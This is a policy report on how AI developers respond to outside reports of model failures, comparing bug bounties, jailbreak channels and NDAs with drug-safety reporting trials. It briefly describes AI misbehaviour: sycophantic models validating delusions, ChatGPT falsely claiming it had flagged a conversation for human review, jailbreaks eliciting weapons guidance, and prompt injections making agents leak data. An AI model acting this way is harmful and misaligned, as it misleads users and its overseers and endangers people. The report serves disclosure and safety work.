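# Answering outsiders who report AI failures: how replies affect reporting, and what developers should promise

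## Who reports AI failures, and what counts as an answer

An external report is a message from someone outside an AI company telling it that its system failed or misbehaved. Companies test their systems before release but cannot foresee every use, and they learn of some failures only because outsiders complain. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. As Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem, and the company noticed it because enough people complained about it at once.

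How a company handles such complaints may affect whether people keep sending them. It can confirm that a report arrived, explain its decision, say what it changed, or do nothing. Researchers have barely studied how these choices affect the reporting of AI failures. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI's reporting practices are far behind those of software security. Most of the useful evidence comes from that field and from others with long experience of outside reports, such as the monitoring of medicines.

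### Four kinds of reporter

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort the people who test AI systems by their relationship to the developer. First-party testers are its own staff, second-party testers work for it under contract, and third-party testers have no contract with it. A contractor has someone to call, but an outsider often has only a company email address. The same is true of the many people who were not testing anything when the system failed.

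Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, was an ordinary user who spent about 300 hours over three weeks in the spring of 2025 exchanging messages with ChatGPT. Its replies convinced him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts from the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, found that the staff's replies were largely generic or irrelevant, and included advice on personalisation settings. ChatGPT had also repeatedly generated messages saying that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he had to ask the company whether the feature existed, even though he had worked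 there for four years. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks has since sued OpenAI.

Safety researchers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. The consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, and found that it would explain where to find matches and how to light them. It also talked at length about sex when the testers raised the subject. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

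Security researchers look for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security firm Check Point, found several serious ones in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to SecurityWeek, Check Point reported them to Anthropic between July and October 2025. It worked with Anthropic's security team on the fixes and published its findings in February 2026, after Anthropic had patched all the weaknesses.

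People used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of Ashley St. Clair into sexualised images, which then circulated on Musk's social network X. By her account, reported in North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026), St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, reported the images to X. It first replied that they broke no rules, then promised not to let anyone use or alter her pictures without her consent. She also claims that images stayed up for up to seven days after she reported them, according to Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*. She sued xAI in January 2026, and xAI countersued on the ground that its user agreement required her to bring the case in Texas. She told Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, that the terms cover her own use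 of the platform, not images that others made of her.

These people need different things from a reply. Check Point could wait months for a repair as long as it knew Anthropic was working on one, but the images stayed in circulation while St. Clair waited.

### Flaws, incidents and vulnerabilities

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *FLARE-AI*, a design for a common reporting form. The bear that PIRG tested had a flaw, because it could give a child dangerous advice, whether or not it ever had. Brooks's case was an incident. The OECD's entry on it in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to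 Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), cites the psychological harm he suffered as a reason for listing it.

Security professionals use the term "vulnerability", which CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, defines as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that flatters a man into a delusion does not fit that definition, and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many reports of bias in AI systems do not fit it either. They propose "flaw" as a wider term for unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This definition can be applied only if the developer has written down what the model is for, so they also want developers to publish that.

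How a flaw is classified can affect whether the developer hears about it before the public does. Under the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developers generally get advance notice of security vulnerabilities, and Transluce will not normally delay publication by more than 60 days. The policy is dated August 2026. For behavioural flaws, such as manipulation or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), Transluce decides case by case whether to give any warning. One consideration is that some of these flaws are unsolved scientific problems, so there is no fix to wait for.

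### What counts as an answer

An answer can come in four stages. An acknowledgement, sent by a person or a machine, confirms receipt without judging the report. The company's staff then do triage, a first sorting of reports by validity, urgency and responsible team. Next, the company sends a decision notice saying whether it accepts the report and why, and then an outcome notice saying what it changed or that it will change nothing. The fourth stage is publication, by the company, the reporter or both, which lets everyone else see the finding, including rival developers whose systems may have the same flaw. Closing the loop means telling the reporter that the report arrived, what the company decided and why, and what changed.

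In real cases, companies skip stages. PIRG received two outcome notices, both quoted by Futurism. OpenAI confirmed by email that it had suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy wrote that it had stopped selling all its products and begun a safety audit. By her own account, St. Clair received a decision notice and later a promise that was hard to reconcile with it. Brooks received many messages but, on Adler's reading, none that dealt with his complaint, since advice about settings does not show whether the company accepts that something went wrong. A company that counted only messages sent would still record his case as answered.

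If the company does not reply, the reporter cannot easily tell whether the report was lost, is waiting in a queue, was rejected, or has already been acted on. With ordinary software, a reporter can often install the latest version and try again. Most commercial AI models run on the developer's own machines, where users cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem after it is fixed, as Cattell and colleagues observe. The same question can also produce different outputs on different days, so a failure that does not recur may have been fixed or may just not have come up again.

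### Four older reporting systems

Check Point followed the custom of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher privately tells a product's maker about a weakness, the two agree when to publish, and the maker fixes the weakness in the meantime. Researchers do this to protect users, to earn credit and, as Cattell and colleagues note, to show good faith and so avoid legal conflict. Some makers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, ban or report people who test in good faith within stated rules. The maker normally tells the researcher whether it could confirm the weakness and when to expect a repair. If the maker stalls, the researcher has some leverage, because they can publish anyway.

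This custom suits weaknesses in the software around an AI model better than it suits the model's behaviour. People expect a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues argue that one junk email getting past a spam filter does not show a flaw in the filter, and that even thousands may call for little more than fresh training data. They consider an easy, repeatable way round the filter worth reporting. Repairing a model may mean retraining it, and if no repair exists, a developer cannot usefully promise to tell the reporter when a patch is ready.

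In a bug bounty, the company also pays outsiders for the reports of weaknesses that it accepts, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Reporters can therefore expect a decision, and payment if their report is accepted. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the bounty platform Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 by testing AI customer-service chatbots over a few weekends, according to Heaton's *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (2026). AI developers run their own bounties, but Longpre and Appel found that these often cover only security flaws. Bounties with that limit exclude complaints like Brooks's.

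Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval. Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare reactions, so doctors, nurses and pharmacists report suspected side effects to a regulator or the manufacturer, and some countries legally require them to. Many countries also accept reports from patients. The reporter usually gets an acknowledgement and sometimes an opinion on whether the drug was the likely cause. Conclusions about the drug itself take longer because they rest on many reports. Analysts of VAERS, the American system for vaccines, look for reactions that are reported more often than expected. Dai and colleagues describe how VAERS reports helped establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men.

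AI failures resemble drug side effects in that one strange conversation proves little, but a hundred similar ones may prove a lot. However, people who report side effects are usually professionals who know what a useful report contains, and a drug's composition stays fixed, whereas a developer may change a model at any time. Drug regulators also don't sell the drugs they receive reports about, while an AI developer may collect reports about its own product. Such a developer can correct the product directly, as Dai and colleagues observe, but it can also ignore what it learns.

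Answering people and learning from their reports can also be separate. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together. VAERS analysts, by contrast, look for patterns, and an individual report matters mainly as part of one.

Platform flagging means reporting a post to the social network or video site that hosts it. The person flagging wants the post removed, and the platform normally confirms that it received the flag, then tells them whether moderators judged that the post broke its rules. This is the closest match for people harmed by AI-generated content, and it leaves much of the work to them. With help from the technology company Loti, the entertainer Paris Hilton has identified more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes (fabricated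 images or videos) of herself, and more than 74,000 of them, roughly 70%, have been removed. In *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough*, Hilton (2026) objects that victims have to find the content, report it and fight for its removal. She is also chief advocacy officer of Loti, which sells a service that does this work.

A flag concerns one post, so deleting the post resolves it, but Grok can still make another image like the one deleted. After xAI announced limits on what Grok's account on X could do with pictures of real people, St. Clair told Nolan that users were still making images of her through the separate Grok app and website.

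### Measuring volume and quality

The simplest measure of reporting is the number of reports received, but it is easy to misread. The numbers below are invented. In each of the last three rows, the company receives 180 reports in a month instead of its usual 100.

| Invented month | People who meet a failure | Share who report it | Valid reports | Junk reports | Total | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
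| Usual month | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| More failures | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 20 | 180 | 89% |
| More willingness to report | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 20 | 180 | 89% |
| More junk | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 100 | 180 | 44% |

The valid share is the fraction of reports received that describe a real problem of the kind asked for. It falls when a month brings more junk reports, but it cannot show whether the product got worse or people became more willing to report, because the reports received look the same in both cases. To tell these apart, the company needs an estimate of how often its system fails that doesn't rely on these reports, for instance from a random sample of conversations. The same problem affects any attempt to measure how replies influence reporting. If a company starts answering people properly in the same month that it releases a worse model, reports will rise even if the replies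 had no effect.

People's willingness to report also varies with the kind of failure. GPT-4o's flattery was funny, easy to demonstrate and visible to almost everyone, so it spread on social media. Dai and colleagues warn that a serious but duller fault affecting a small group might not.

The 160 valid reports in the table might include many duplicates and concern only a dozen different flaws. Staff merge reports about the same flaw to get the number of distinct valid reports. A second report of a known weakness usually adds little for a security team, but repeated reports about a model's behaviour are evidence of how widespread the problem is, so a developer has reason to keep both the total and the distinct count.

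Quality has several measures besides the valid share. Completeness is the extent to which a report contains what staff need to act on it, such as the model and version, how the person reached the model (for example, through a website or another company's product) and the steps that led to the failure. Because outputs vary, Longpre and Appel also recommend stating how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. Longpre and colleagues judge that asking for more detail speeds up triage but makes people less likely to submit anything, and existing forms balance these two effects very differently. Severity is how much harm a flaw has done or could do. To make a useful comparison, a company has to grade severity by the same rules before and after any change in its replies.

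The return rate is the fraction of reporters who report again within a stated period. Of these measures, it comes closest to showing how an answer affected the person who received it. It works well for security researchers, who find weaknesses for a living, but badly for people like Brooks and St. Clair, who hope to have nothing more to report.

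## What a reporter hears from AI developers today

Large AI developers run several channels for private reports, and what a researcher hears back depends heavily on which one they use. Developers make their firmest promises to reply in the channels for conventional security weaknesses, but these exclude jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers promise little in most of the channels that accept jailbreaks, and some of these channels require the researcher to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the findings secret.

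### Finding a channel

For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only four belong to AI developers, two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Most of the others belong to public databases of AI failures or to security bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes vulnerability reports to the companies affected. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

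Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine offer some way of making a report public, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. OpenAI's form for general users to report harmful content does none of these. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but a company cannot reply to someone who leaves no contact details.

Longpre and colleagues compared what each form asks for and where the information goes, but not whether anyone replies. Part of the comparison is now out of date. They looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and sent reporters to its bug bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

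Many people never find a form for reporting AI failures. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine employees of AI developers. Many of the AI researchers among them did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel suited a particular flaw. Even fewer knew about the security bodies. The study gives no figures for this, and the experts came mainly from North America and Europe. If people who look for flaws professionally do not know where to report them, ordinary users are unlikely to know either. Better replies would not solve this problem, because developers can reply only to people who have already found a channel.

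Some researchers who had found flaws affecting several companies' models asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. The answer was often to fill in several forms, each with different questions. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a reporter who tells only one company may leave the others unaware.

The common form they designed, also called FLARE-AI, opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up guidance on contacting the proper authorities, since possessing such material can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, though a reporter can fill in up to 30.

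The reporter can then download the finished report, send it to developers, security agencies and databases of their choice, or do both. The tool does not keep a copy by default. It is designed to let recipients send status updates to the reporter, but they are not required to do so.

In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Some terms confused them, and some questions lacked an "unknown" option. The designers then fixed both problems. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster triage, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

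### The feedback button

The quickest way to report a bad answer is the feedback button beneath it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying Google's button in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Both are campaigning for better reporting channels and describe their own attempts to use the existing ones, so their account shows what can happen to a report but not how often it does.

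Users who pressed the thumbs-down on an answer from Google's model could label it as offensive or unsafe, or as a case in which the model took a harmful action. Google did not confirm that it had received the report and gave them no way to track it. Google also offers a form for legal complaints, on which users explain why an answer is unlawful in their country. It warns them that submitting the form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

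Neither route let them describe a jailbreak. They could complain about a single answer but not explain the method that produced it, which Google's staff would need to know to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no limits on what a user may publish afterwards. That freedom is of little use with a dangerous jailbreak, because publishing the method would also give it to people who want to misuse it.

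The button may work well enough for milder failures, since a sudden rise in bad ratings could reveal a problem like GPT-4o's flattery. Someone who spends two seconds on a report probably doesn't expect a personal reply. But the button becomes a problem when it is the main way to report a serious, detailed finding.

### An email to the company

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, excludes problems with its models from its bug bounty and directs people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. By his account, he attached screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

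The automated reply counts as an acknowledgement, but Barton-Cooper received no decision notice or outcome notice, so he could not tell whether staff had fixed the problem or never opened his report. His case shows that even a report of a possible chemical weapons risk can receive only an automated reply, though one case is not enough to establish how SpaceXAI usually treats reports.

Anthropic also has an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems. In the version of its bug bounty policy dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks people to include enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Researchers outside the private bounties can therefore email Anthropic about a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay complains that they have nowhere safe to send one. However, Anthropic sets no deadline for answering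 these emails and does not promise a decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to approach people they knew inside companies to get attention for their findings, which most reporters cannot do.

The rules for someone who writes to that address are also unclear. Anthropic asks people who find vulnerabilities not to publish them until it agrees, and it promises not to sue those who follow its policy in good faith. The same policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty, so a researcher who finds one cannot be sure that either the restriction or the protection applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to make a model produce harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so this uncertainty may discourage some people from reporting.

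OpenAI's written terms are no clearer on this point. Its policy on security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and ways around its content rules. OpenAI encourages people to report AI safety problems through "dedicated channels", but the policy does not name them. Its general disclosure page offers an encrypted form for security incidents, gives no reply time, and requires reporters to share their information "unconditionally".

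### Public bug bounties

A researcher who reports an ordinary security weakness gets firmer promises. Under its public bounty, Anthropic promises to confirm receipt within three business days and to evaluate the report promptly. If it decides the vulnerability is real, it will tell the reporter and take steps to fix it. It also promises to do its best to keep reporters informed.

Anthropic sets no deadlines after the first three days. Its promise to confirm a finding covers only reports that it accepts. Someone whose report it rejects has to rely on the general promise of best efforts, which does not mention giving reasons. In the disclosure programme it closed in May, Anthropic had also promised to confirm its plan for a repair, where applicable, "within an established timeline", and to work with reporters towards timely publication. Neither promise appears in the bounty policy that replaced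 the programme.

Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Researchers who published anyway because Anthropic was stalling would break the policy and could lose the safe harbour. Researchers may still tell other companies about similar weaknesses in those companies' own products.

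Anthropic says in the policy that it is working on a broad fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompts, and that it will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Researchers who read this before they start can choose to work on something else.

OpenAI likewise aims to confirm receipt of security reports within three business days. It then investigates and gives updates "when there is noteworthy information to share, as appropriate". On a literal reading, a reporter whose case has not moved for two months hears nothing. OpenAI asks reporters to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and afterwards agrees a publication date with them. When the bounty opened in April 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report, but the 2025 policy contains no such period.

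Reporters may also be unable to get a public record of their finding in the CVE catalogue. OpenAI generally assigns entries only for software it distributes, such as a program people install, and not for weaknesses on its own servers.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the programme mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A typical report might show that an attacker can make an agent leak a user's private data by hiding text on a web page. The attack has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, though OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix. The announcement contains no deadline for replying to reports. According to SecurityWeek, the programme follows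 the rules of the older security bounty, with some additions. In a news report, Quinn puts the maximum safety reward at $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts six rewarded reports in the history of OpenAI's safety programme and an average recent payment of $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, though few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be reluctant to pay. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted and why. The author also objects to the 50% rule, because an attack that succeeds only once can still do serious damage.

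OpenAI changed its security bounty again in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Well-documented reports now earn a multiple of the basic reward, and a five-tier loyalty scheme pays higher-tier researchers more. OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still awaiting payment and agreed to top up rewards from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under them.

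OpenAI is therefore using bonuses to encourage better reports and repeat reporting. Pogorelec mentions no new deadline for replies. If more reporters return in 2027, the bonuses could be the reason, whether or not OpenAI's replies change.

### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google's bounty pays for AI flaws that threaten users' security. One example in the forum post is a calendar invitation that an attacker writes to make the recipient's AI assistant do something the recipient never intended. Longpre and colleagues found that Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in the bounty. Google sends reports of content that breaks its rules to other channels.

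According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says a disclosure programme is not the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It considers the tools inside its products a better place for jailbreak reports. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, writing on the page for its first bounty that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs" (quoted by TechTarget).

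Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the repairs have to take so long, writing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The two positions could both be right, since a company might be able to block a known trick within days and still need years to build a model that resists tricks nobody has thought of yet. If so, reports of individual jailbreaks are useful even though no single report leads to a complete solution.

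Google's argument is also about repairs, and a slow repair is a weak reason for not replying. Its staff could confirm that they had received a report, or say that they already knew about the problem, even if they had no fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and mention no alternative at Meta. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, in which outside experts gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment, SpaceXAI a D-, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ each. These grades also reflect how well the companies test their own models, so they are only indirect evidence of how the companies treat reporters.

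### Private bounties and non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through bounties that researchers can join only by application or invitation. The forum post describes an OpenAI bounty that offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five test questions on biological safety. The bounty ran for about three months and covered the model only in one desktop program. OpenAI accepted only people with experience in security, biosecurity or testing AI systems. Anthropic's equivalent pays up to $35,000 and also asks for relevant experience.

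Participants in both must sign an NDA. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", which includes the company's replies, so a participant who felt badly treated could not publish the correspondence. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, even ones it has already resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies judge submissions against criteria researchers cannot see.

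Some secrecy is justified, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. A working method for extracting weapons advice is dangerous until the developer has blocked it, and perhaps afterwards if it works on other models. That is a good reason to keep the method private for a time, but it seems a weaker reason to prevent a researcher from ever saying that they found a problem and the company fixed it.

These terms may put some people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Other commenters complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. These people chose to comment, so their complaints do not show how many qualified researchers stayed away.

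Anthropic has tried more open arrangements. In May 2025 it published a form where anyone could submit a universal jailbreak, and a test question that the jailbreak had to get a model to answer. According to the forum post, Anthropic promised to contact submitters within seven days if their jailbreak succeeded. Someone who had heard nothing after seven days might have concluded that the jailbreak had failed, but could not rule out that nobody had looked at it.

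In 2026, Anthropic launched a more generous programme on HackerOne, inviting security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 for review. The US government had shut down access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, days after its release because of an alleged jailbreak that produced help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that the programme would be part of Anthropic's response.

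Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of Anthropic's programme as of August. Anyone may submit without signing an NDA, researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. The essay mentions no deadline for a decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of government pressure, since it keeps its programme for biological and chemical weapons closed although those risks are no less severe. The open programme suggests that a company can address jailbreaks without silencing the people who report them, though it covers only one model and one type of harm.

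The table sets out the main routes, on terms dating from November 2025 to August 2026.

| Company and route | Takes jailbreaks? | Confirms receipt? | Promises a decision? | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, thumbs-down | Single answers only | No | No | No terms described |
| SpaceXAI, safety email | Yes | Automatically, in one known case | None reported | No terms described |
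| Anthropic, safety email | Yes | No deadline | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic, public bounty | No | Within 3 business days | Only if it accepts the report; no deadline | Nothing until Anthropic agrees in writing |
| OpenAI, security reports | No | Aims for 3 business days | Investigates; no deadline | Details after a fix, at an agreed time |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | No | No deadline announced | No deadline announced | Security bounty's rules apply |
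| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber only, in Fable 5 | No deadline described | Reviews submissions; no deadline described | Findings, at an agreed time |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, private bounties | Yes, from accepted applicants | No deadline described | Grades submissions; no deadline described | Nothing without consent |

Only two of these routes have a deadline in days, and both deadlines are for confirming receipt. An automatic message would meet either one. A company could therefore meet every deadline it has set itself and still leave all its reporters in the same position as Barton-Cooper after writing to SpaceXAI.

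Contacts inside a company help a reporter, but only to a limited extent. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at others. He says the companies listen, but they dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act on any particular report.

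## Confirming receipt and replying with useful information

AI developers' firmest promise to outside reporters is to confirm receipt, but a confirmation may not make people more likely to report again or to report better. The closest thing to a direct test is a Swedish drug-safety trial that compared a basic reply with a more informative one. More doctors reported again after the informative reply, but the trial was too small to show how much difference the added information made.

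### A trial with Swedish doctors

From January to March 2006, researchers in western Sweden ran a randomised trial with doctors who had reported a suspected side effect. They assigned the doctors to one of two replies according to workplace address. Sixty-six doctors received the usual feedback, and another 49 received that feedback plus information from the regional drug information centre about the drug they had reported. The researchers counted how many doctors sent further reports during those three months and the next six.

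Among doctors who got the extra information, 39% reported again, compared with 22% of those who got the usual feedback. If the extra information had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred (P = 0.039).

These percentages correspond to about 14 of 66 doctors and 19 of 49. (Fourteen of 66 is closer to 21%, but 14 reproduces the published P value and 15 does not.) The difference is about 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly 1 to 34 points. The extra information may therefore have more than doubled the return rate or barely changed it. If one more doctor in the usual-feedback group had reported again, the P value would have been 0.06, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

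Even that interval is probably too narrow. Colleagues at the same address got the same kind of reply, so one clinic whose doctors were unusually keen on reporting could have supplied several of the 19 returning doctors. The published P value matches a calculation that treats every doctor as independent. If each workplace had two participating doctors on average and colleagues behaved slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the P value would be about 0.05.

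The trial also did not compare replying with not replying, because every doctor got a reply. All of them had already reported at least once, so the result concerns keeping reporters rather than finding new ones. Swedish law requires doctors to report certain side effects, whereas nobody has to tell an AI company about a bad answer. The researchers counted how many doctors reported again but did not grade their reports, so a doctor who reported a trivial, well-known reaction counted as much as one who reported a new danger.

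Two weeks after the feedback, the researchers asked the doctors what they thought of it. On a six-point scale from too little information to too much, the usual feedback scored 3.6 on average and the fuller version 4.1. The doctors' ratings of quality and overall impression did not detectably differ between the two versions. The doctors therefore did not clearly prefer the reply that brought more of them back, and a developer that judged its replies only by satisfaction scores could miss an effect like this.

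### Information sent to people who had not reported

The extra information may have worked simply by reminding doctors that the reporting system existed. Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011), in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, tested something close to a pure reminder. They randomly divided all 151 primary care units in the Swedish region of Västra Götaland into two groups and sent one group three one-page letters during 2008. Each letter described a recent case and explained what to report and how. The letters were meant for staff whether or not they had reported anything before.

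The 77 units in the letter group sent 79 reports that year, and the 74 control units sent 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). One unit in the letter group sent 20 of the 79 reports.

The results for quality were more encouraging. Johansson and colleagues classed a report as high quality if Swedish rules called for it because the reaction was serious, was unexpected, or involved a new drug and was not already listed as common. Units in the letter group sent 37 such reports and control units sent 15 (P = 0.048). This definition covers whether staff chose the right reactions to report, but not whether they filled in the form properly. The letter group had also sent more in 2007, before the trial (30 to 19), so about half of the 2008 gap already existed.

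Many of the letters never reached the staff they were meant for. The researchers posted them to each unit's secretary to hand out, and in a later questionnaire only 29% of respondents in the letter group remembered receiving one. In the control group, 19% also remembered receiving one, perhaps because some staff worked at more than one unit. Johansson and colleagues estimated the trial's statistical power at 17%, so it would usually miss a real difference of the size they observed.

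*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined this trial with an earlier one that used emails. The letters and emails were associated with 28% more reports, but the confidence interval ran from less than half as many to almost four times as many, and the reviewers concluded that they do not know whether such messages work. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) tells clinicians that sending letters or emails does not affect the number of reports, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

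The Cochrane review by Shalviri and colleagues covers 15 studies of ways to raise reporting by health professionals. The clearest gains came from teaching sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, combined with a reminder card and a reporting form. These roughly tripled the number of reports (interval 1.5 to 5.9 times as many), and reports of unexpected reactions rose nearly fivefold. Shalviri and colleagues rate their certainty in these figures as low, and four of the five trials that produced them used the same 15 groups of Portuguese hospitals and clinics.

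None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so the reviewers could not tell how many of the additional reports were false. Some were probably valid, because reports in which the drug was a probable or definite cause also rose about two and a half times.

None of the 15 studies, which do not include the Swedish feedback trial, isolated the effect of replying to people who had reported. Three tested packages of measures that variously included letters of appreciation, payments, fines and training, so their results can't show what a thank-you achieves alone. Another review of attempts to increase reporting, summarised in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, lists feedback to reporters as 5.3% of the strategies tried. The listed percentages fit a total of 19 strategies, so feedback was only one of them.

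### Large effects that fade

A big rise in reporting may not last. Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, randomly chose one of three Israeli hospitals for a five-month campaign aimed at doctors and nurses in its internal medicine departments. They put up posters, gave 45-minute lectures, visited the departments twice a week and texted staff every two weeks. Reporting rose sharply, with an adjusted odds ratio of 74 (interval 21 to 260) compared with the other two hospitals. Over the nine months after the campaign, it fell almost to its starting level and ended below that of the control hospitals.

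The figure of 74 reflects more than the campaign, because staff at the chosen hospital could also write their reports in paper binders kept in the departments. Of that hospital's 288 reports, 285 arrived that way. Staff at the other two hospitals had to use the health ministry's website and sent 48 reports through it. Potlog Shchory and colleagues therefore compared a campaign and an easier channel with neither. Only one hospital had the campaign and the binders, so some other local event could also have affected reporting there.

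Reporting collapsed once the campaign's visits and messages stopped, even though the binders remained available. Similarly, adding a feedback button may not be enough to keep useful reports coming to an AI developer. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* (Kronenfeld, Gamsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern at a children's facility, where reports rose sharply during a programme and returned to baseline after a year. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

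Replies could affect reporting for longer than campaigns do, because each new report prompts another reply, but nobody has shown this. The Swedish feedback trial ended after six months of follow-up, and any effect of the fuller letter may have been partly due to its novelty. A developer that improves its replies should measure how often reporters report again after a year, when the same people have read several replies.

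### What reporters say they want

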